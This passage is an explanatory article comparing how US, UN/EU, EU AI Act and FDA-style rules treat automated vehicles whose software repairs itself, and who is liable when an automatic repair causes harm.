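The main federal control comes afterwards. Once a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA. It must also notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. The manufacturer must report the defect even if it has already sent out new software. Waymo, for example, filed its school-bus recall after it had corrected the cars.

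Suppose 40 self-repairing cars in a fleet each hit a chain during one month, and each adds a hazard region. Every repair is small and successful, and no engineer looks at any of them. Together they are strong evidence that the perception module cannot detect chains, which may well be a safety defect in every car. The manufacturer cannot sensibly leave that judgement to the software that added the hazard regions. The manufacturer needs a rule that brings repeated repairs to a person's attention, such as a review after the third region with the same apparent cause.

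The new global regulation will not change this soon. The United States voted for it, but each country then follows its own process and may decline to adopt it by giving a written reason, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include a chapter on monitoring and improvements after deployment.

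### The rules compared by repair

The table applies the vehicle rules to a road vehicle and each other set of rules to a product it covers. The entries are interpretations of general rules, since no regulator has ruled on these particular repairs.

| Repair | FDA-style plan | UN and EU vehicle approval | EU AI Act, where it applies in full | US federal vehicle law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard region | Easy to describe in advance | Probably no new approval if the authority examined the procedure and the vehicle stays in its approved domain | No new assessment if documented in advance | No prior approval; may be part of a recall remedy |
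| Controller change | Possible if the plan fixes the range or the method of proof | None for settings already approved; probably an extension for a new rule | The same, if the provider documented the range or method | No prior approval, but braking and steering must still meet the standards |
| Retraining | Possible if the plan fixes the data, tests and pass marks | A new version, which needs approval if it affects approved functions | Possible for changes determined in advance | No prior approval; reporting duties if the old or new version has a safety defect |
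| Redesign | Usually needs a new submission, because few redesigns can be described beforehand | A new or extended approval | Usually a new assessment | No prior approval; the manufacturer certifies new vehicles itself |

None of these regimes bans self-repair as such. UN and EU rules forbid manufacturers from putting approval-relevant software into service without the required approval, however well it performed in tests. They also forbid driving outside the approved domain, so a vehicle cannot respond to a blocked route by expanding the area where it drives. A medical device can make only the changes included in its plan. In the United States, a manufacturer must still report a safety defect even if its software has already fixed it.

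Regulation 156 does not settle whether a hazard region is a software update or ordinary data, like a report of a traffic jam. It requires the manufacturer to have a process for deciding whether an update affects an approval, but a program might do much of that assessment. Monitoring and end-to-end driving systems are on the agenda for the first session of the next round of UN talks, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole driving task. It would have no separate perception module to retrain, so even a small repair could affect everything the authority approved.

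### Who answers for an automatic repair

Suppose a vehicle closes an entrance on its own, and the detour causes a second vehicle to hit a cyclist. Any claim would be against the people and companies responsible for the first vehicle, because no legal regime treats the vehicle itself as the responsible party.

The manufacturer is usually responsible for meeting the safety rules. The EU's requirements for self-parking cars explicitly make the manufacturer alone responsible for compliance, even if another company operates the system. Responsibility is less clear when one company makes the car and another makes the driving system. Britain has raised the idea of approving driving systems separately, but its paper listed unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

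Compensation for the cyclist is a separate matter, covered by the EU's new Product Liability Directive if the vehicle was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it arises from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. Courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning. So a manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that the vehicle was safe when it left the factory and made the bad repair later.

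The operator may also have to pay. If it allowed regions of 100 metres when the manufacturer recommended ten, or ignored a backlog of warnings, the cyclist could argue that the operator was negligent. If the operator substantially changed the perception module by retraining it in its own data centre, outside the manufacturer's control, the directive would treat the operator as the manufacturer of the modified product. In the United States, state law on negligence and defective products would mostly decide such a case.

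Even if an authority had approved the repair procedure, the cyclist could still bring a claim arguing that the software was defective or that the operator had not followed the procedure. The company would need to show which version each vehicle was running, what evidence prompted the repair, which checks the repair passed and who had set the limits. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not.
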